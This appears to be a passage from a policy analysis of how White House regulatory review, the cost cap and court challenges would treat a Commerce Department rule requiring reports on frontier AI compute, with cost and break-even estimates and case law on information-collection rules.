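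The European experience does not help with this choice because the Commission's impact assessment predates the AI Act's compute threshold. The assessment accompanied the original proposal in April 2021, which contained no such threshold, and negotiators added the figure of 10^25 operations in 2023.

### Summary table

All amounts are yearly and compare the 2024 proposal with the December 2026 baseline.

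| Effect | Estimate |
|---|---|
| **Quantified** | |
| Companies' time | $750,000 officially; $7.5 million in the fuller estimate |
| Government staff | $10 million |
| Leaks of sensitive reports | $2 million |
| Mistaken interventions | $2 million |
| Total cost | $21.5 million; range $750,000 to $75 million |
| **Break-even** | |
| Cut in the chance of the reference catastrophe | 0.0215 percentage points; range 0.00075 to 0.075 |
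| Cut in the chance of a $1 billion event | 2.15 percentage points; range 0.075 to 7.5 |
| Share of the risk the rule might remove | 2.5 percent, if officials can act on the reports |
| **Unquantified** | |
| Better planning for defense | Benefit; may be large, since it is the stated purpose |
| Commercial losses avoided through safer model weights | Benefit; depends on whether questions lead companies to improve security |
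| Export violations detected | Benefit; probably small |
| Data for later safety rules | Benefit; depends on which decision they inform |
| Faster development of risky models | Cost; depends on how officials use the reports |
| Energy planning | Close to zero |

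## How White House reviewers and courts test the analysis

Commerce labeled its 2024 proposal for a compute reporting rule significant, and an agency can't publish a significant rule until the White House's regulatory office, OIRA, has finished reviewing it. OIRA considers whether the rule fits the President's priorities and whether its benefits justify its costs. After the agency publishes the final rule, companies that have to comply can challenge it in court, where a judge considers whether the statute allows the rule and whether the agency explained it properly.

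### OIRA review

Clark (2025), in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215*, describes the process for agencies that are new to it:

1. The agency lists its planned rules and says which ones it considers significant. An OIRA desk officer normally replies within 10 business days.
2. The agency submits a complete draft of each significant rule, including any impact analysis. Review can take up to 90 days.
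3. OIRA sends the draft to other affected agencies, White House policy councils and legal offices, which comment on it.
4. The agency answers the comments and revises the draft. OIRA also hosts calls with members of the public who ask to give their views.
5. OIRA clears the rule, with or without changes, or returns it for reconsideration. The agency can also withdraw it.

OIRA usually reviews a rule twice, first as a proposal and then in its final form. It may return a rule because the analysis is poor or doesn't justify the standard the agency chose, or because the rule conflicts with the President's policies.

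Few rules fail review outright. Susan Dudley reported in 2022 that agencies had withdrawn about 6 percent of rules during review and that OIRA had returned less than 1 percent. Returns were more common in 2001, when OIRA sent back 14 rules, but they fell to four in 2002 and to two or fewer in each later year of the George W. Bush administration. These figures probably understate OIRA's influence, because they leave out rules that agencies weakened during review or never submitted.

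An AI rule would not be unusual if it lacked a dollar value for its benefits. Cecot and Hahn (2020) looked at 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018 and found that only 37 quantified at least some costs and some benefits. OIRA also has few people to check the details. *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review* (Graham and Noe 2026) cites a count of 58 full-time staff in fiscal year 2025.

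Since April 21, 2025, independent agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission have also had to submit their rules for White House review. A Supreme Court decision has since left the FTC as beholden to the White House as the Justice Department is, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*. An AI rule from an independent agency would therefore now go through White House review.

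Under Clark's guidance, if an analysis of a rule that collects information counts the safety gains from acting on that information, it must also count the cost of those actions. If Commerce's questions led 15 companies to spend an extra $1 million a year each on safeguards, the fuller cost estimate for compute reporting would rise from $21.5 million to $36.5 million. The break-even cut in the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe would rise from 0.0215 to 0.0365 percentage points.

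### The ten-for-one order and the cost cap

Executive Order 14192, which President Trump signed on January 31, 2025, tells agencies to identify ten existing rules to repeal for each new one. It also required the total cost of new rules, minus the savings from repeals, to be "significantly less than zero" in fiscal year 2025. For later years, the Office of Management and Budget sets a cost limit for each agency.

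The cap counts costs and ignores benefits. Suppose a rule costs $50 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of the reference catastrophe by 0.5 percentage points, which is worth $500 million. Under the cap it counts as $50 million, the same as a rule with no benefits at all. To issue it, the agency has to find repeals that save at least $50 million. If they save exactly that much, the two costs cancel out, and the net gain from the whole package is

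$500 million − benefits lost through the repeals

The package satisfies the cap either way, but it produces a net gain of $400 million if the repealed rules provided $100 million in benefits and a net loss of $100 million if they provided $600 million.

Any rule with large benefits has this problem, but it may be worse for tail-risk rules. Nobody can point to the disaster that a rule prevented, so officials who need savings may find such a rule easy to repeal. Some evidence comes from President Trump's first term, when agencies had to repeal two rules for each new one. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2021 that three of the five agencies it examined had not had to postpone planned rules, but that the Coast Guard had given lower priority to 13 projects, including rules on commercial fishing vessels and offshore activities.

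Agencies have not yet shown that they are meeting the new ratio of ten repeals for each new rule. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Regulatory Costberg is melting* (2026) counts 64 economically significant rules that agencies had recently completed. Of these, 25 were deregulatory, 12 were regulatory, and 27 were exempt or outside the count. The 12 regulatory rules would require 120 repeals, though agencies can also count smaller rules and withdrawn guidance toward that total.

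An agency could easily offset the compute reporting rule's official cost of $750,000 a year, but it might have more trouble finding ten rules to repeal, unless the reporting rule were exempt.

### Whether an AI reporting rule would be exempt

The cost cap does not apply to rules issued for a military, national security, homeland security, foreign affairs or immigration-related function. The 2024 compute proposal would probably qualify for this exemption because its stated purpose was national defense.

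The exemption from OIRA review is narrower. As Clark explains, it covers military and foreign affairs functions but excludes rules on exporting or importing non-defense goods and services. Commerce labeled its proposal significant, so it evidently did not rely on this exemption. A compute reporting rule could easily be exempt from the cost cap and still need OIRA's approval.

Eighteen of the 64 completed rules on the institute's list were fully or partly exempt, including all three from the Department of Homeland Security. One of those three collects biometric data from foreign travelers, so even a rule that only gathers information can be exempt. But that rule is a weak precedent for AI because it most likely qualified as an immigration rule.

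The main benefit an analysis claims could affect whether the rule qualifies for this exemption. Relying mainly on stopping terrorists from misusing AI would support the case for exemption, while relying mainly on preventing civilian accidents would weaken it. An FTC rule to protect consumers from AI would probably not qualify. The budget office would heavily influence that decision, so the administration's attitude to the rule may matter as much as the wording.

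### The "arbitrary and capricious" standard

The Administrative Procedure Act requires courts to set aside rules that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". An agency passes this test if it considers the important aspects of the problem, explains how the evidence led to its decision, and gives reasons for rejecting obvious alternatives. Judges are not supposed to replace the agency's policy choice with their own.

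This leaves agencies a lot of freedom over methods. Sunstein suggested in 2018 that an agency should have no difficulty defending a value of a statistical life of about $10 million and standard discount rates, but would have trouble defending a value of $1 million or $30 million, or a decision to discount costs but not benefits.

Courts also ask whether the statute authorizes the rule. If the statute allows only regulation that is "appropriate and necessary", that question can also involve costs and benefits, as it did in *Michigan v. EPA*.

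### Three rulings on rules that collect information

| Rule | Claimed benefit | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives data from investment funds | Help in preventing financial crises, with no dollar value | Registration and reporting | D.C. Circuit upheld it in 2013 |
| Location tracking for charter boats | Confirmation of when boats leave the dock and return | $3,000 a boat, then $40 to $75 a month, plus lost privacy | Fifth Circuit struck it down in 2023 |
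| Longer form for companies planning to merge | More illegal mergers caught and staff time saved | $139.3 million a year | Texas district court struck it down in 2026 |

In *Investment Company Institute v. CFTC*, the fund industry objected that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission had not quantified the value of its data in preventing future crises. The industry lost in the district court and again on appeal, where the court said that the law does not require agencies "to measure the immeasurable" and that discussing the benefits in words was enough.

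The court was applying a statute that required the commission to consider and evaluate costs and benefits. Sunstein thought the same principle should hold under the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. In his example, a rule costs $600 million and lowers the risk of a financial crisis by an unknown amount. He thought the agency would be wise to include a break-even analysis, but a court should not insist on one.

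The boat-tracking rule applied to charter boats in the Gulf of Mexico, whose owners earned about $26,000 a year on average. Equipment and service fees would have taken 13 to 15 percent of that in the first year. Judge Elrod (2023), in *Mexican Gulf Fishing Company v. United States Department of Commerce*, held that a "necessary and appropriate" rule must at a minimum have benefits that reasonably outweigh its costs, and counted constant tracking as a "massive privacy cost".

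Judge Elrod thought the location data added almost no benefit because owners already had to report their trips, and the government's lawyer could not name one inaccurate report. Elrod accepted that an agency doesn't always need evidence of a violation before it starts checking for them. The ruling reversed a district court that had upheld the rule, but only two of the three judges joined the part on costs and benefits.

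One remark in the opinion could help justify a rule meant to prevent catastrophes. Elrod quoted a 1984 decision saying that a rule's cost is not unreasonable if the rule "in fact alleviates a grave danger". An AI catastrophe would be a grave danger, but to satisfy the words "in fact", the agency would need evidence that reports reduce that danger.

The FTC case involved much more money. Companies planning large mergers must notify the government first, and in 2024 the FTC expanded the form they fill in. The official estimate was that each filing would take 105 hours instead of 37, at $583 an hour, for 3,515 filings a year:

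68 × $583 × 3,515 = $139.3 million

In *Chamber of Commerce v. Federal Trade Commission* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas found the benefits of the FTC's new merger form "illusory or, at least, unsubstantiated". The FTC's lawyers could not identify a single illegal merger in 46 years that the new form would have stopped. The agency relied on a study of harmful hospital mergers, but it had investigated those mergers using the old form and failed to stop them for other reasons, such as weak evidence or too few staff.

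The court also doubted the savings in staff time. About 92 percent of reported mergers need no investigation, yet every company would have had to fill in the longer form. The FTC did not adequately explain why it could not ask for more information only in suspicious cases. The rule therefore exceeded the agency's authority and was also arbitrary and capricious.

A break-even calculation might have helped the FTC, because it would at least have given the court a specific claim to assess. About 3 percent of filings, or 105 a year, lead to a detailed demand for documents known as a second request, which costs companies an average of $4.3 million according to a 2014 estimate. The new form would pay for itself if it made 32 of these requests unnecessary, or nearly a third. The FTC said the form would lead to narrower and better-targeted second requests, but did not argue that it would eliminate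 or greatly reduce them.

In March, the Fifth Circuit refused to suspend the ruling that vacated the 2024 HSR rule, and the FTC went back to the old form (Bromley, English and Todaro, *FTC Reverts to Old HSR Form After Fifth Circuit Denial*, 2026). In May, the court paused the appeal until December 31, 2026, without deciding who was right (Gibson Dunn, *Fifth Circuit Pauses Appeal of Decision Vacating 2024 HSR Rule*, 2026). The government expected to propose a replacement by then. Unlike the 2024 form, the replacement will have to go through OIRA review.

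### What a compute reporting analysis would have to show

Commerce most needs to show what the reports would add. It could make a good case for advance notice of training runs and for data on computing clusters, but not for incident reports that duplicate state requirements. Leaving out the duplicate questions would reduce the rule's benefit only slightly and would remove an easy target for a lawsuit.

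Commerce would also need examples. The FTC lost partly because it couldn't name a merger that the old form had missed, despite decades of experience with that form. Commerce has no comparable record, so a court might expect less, but even one real case in which earlier notice would have changed a decision would help a lot. The eleven-month gap in Anthropic's misuse classifiers could be such a case, but Commerce would have to show that its questions would have led someone to notice the gap sooner.

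Costs should be easier to defend. At the FTC's rate of $583 an hour, the official estimate of 5,000 hours comes to $2.9 million a year, about 2 percent of the cost of the merger form. The rule would also cover perhaps 15 companies, all of which do the work in question, so few would pay for reports of no interest to the government. But under *Michigan v. EPA* any disadvantage counts as a cost, so the analysis should include leaks, mistaken interventions and lost confidentiality as well as paperwork.

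The analysis should compare the rule with voluntary testing, annual reports and a higher threshold, and explain what each alternative would miss. The earlier comparison of quarterly and annual reports rests on stated assumptions that a critic can challenge. The FTC's rejection of alternatives lacked that kind of reasoning.

The Defense Production Act may give Commerce more freedom than the fisheries and merger statutes did. It lets the President demand information that is "necessary or appropriate", at the President's discretion, so a court might not make legal authority depend on benefits exceeding costs. Commerce would still have to meet the arbitrary-and-capricious standard. A break-even table with a wide range would probably satisfy the court that decided the 2013 case. A Texas court would want evidence that reports remove 2.5 percent of the risk, a figure that is only illustrative at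 present.

### What has changed since 2024

In early 2024 there was good reason to think cost-benefit review would seldom stop a frontier AI rule. OIRA usually worked with agencies to improve their rules, and an administration that wanted a strict rule could generally get one. About 30 percent of challenged rules failed in court, but mostly over procedure or legal authority. Agencies only had to give a reason for each controversial choice in their analysis, and the 2013 ruling suggested that they could describe the benefits of data collection in words instead of quantifying them. The main doubts were about a future Trump administration and judges who might not follow precedent.

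Graham and Noe see courts moving toward a general rule that regulations must do more good than harm. They point to two Supreme Court decisions from June 2024. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, and *Ohio v. EPA* halted a pollution rule because the agency had not responded adequately to comments. They think *Loper Bright* makes cost-benefit analysis necessary for agencies. They acknowledge that their years at OIRA, which Graham headed from 2001 to 2006, may bias them.

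The trend is real but less general than Graham and Noe suggest. Neither 2024 decision requires a formal cost-benefit analysis. The lower-court rulings since 2023 that they cite on balancing costs and benefits all come from the Fifth Circuit or from federal district courts in Texas and Louisiana. But challengers can often arrange to sue there. In the FTC case, one plaintiff was the chamber of commerce in Longview, Texas, which the FTC tried and failed to have removed from the case. A trade group with AI companies among its Texas members could probably sue there too.

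The earlier optimism still seems reasonable for a cheap, narrow reporting rule with a well-supported analysis, but less so for an expensive rule justified by the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe. Graham and Noe themselves expect that more targeted and better supported rules may succeed. The White House's cost cap has added an obstacle that even a very good analysis can't remove, although the national security exemption may help.

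The effect of losing in court could also change. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Urges High Court To Curb APA Rule Vacatur*, the administration has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether judges may cancel a rule for everyone or only for the parties that sued. The narrower remedy would have kept the FTC's form in force for most companies. It would protect a compute reporting rule less, because one trade group could represent most of the companies covered.

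Congress can also cancel a recent rule by passing a resolution that the President signs, and the agency then can't reissue it in substantially the same form without a new law. Graham and Noe count 42 such cancellations from 1996 to early February 2026, 22 of them in President Trump's second term. Large net benefits would not protect an AI rule from cancellation, because cost-benefit analysis has no formal role in the process.
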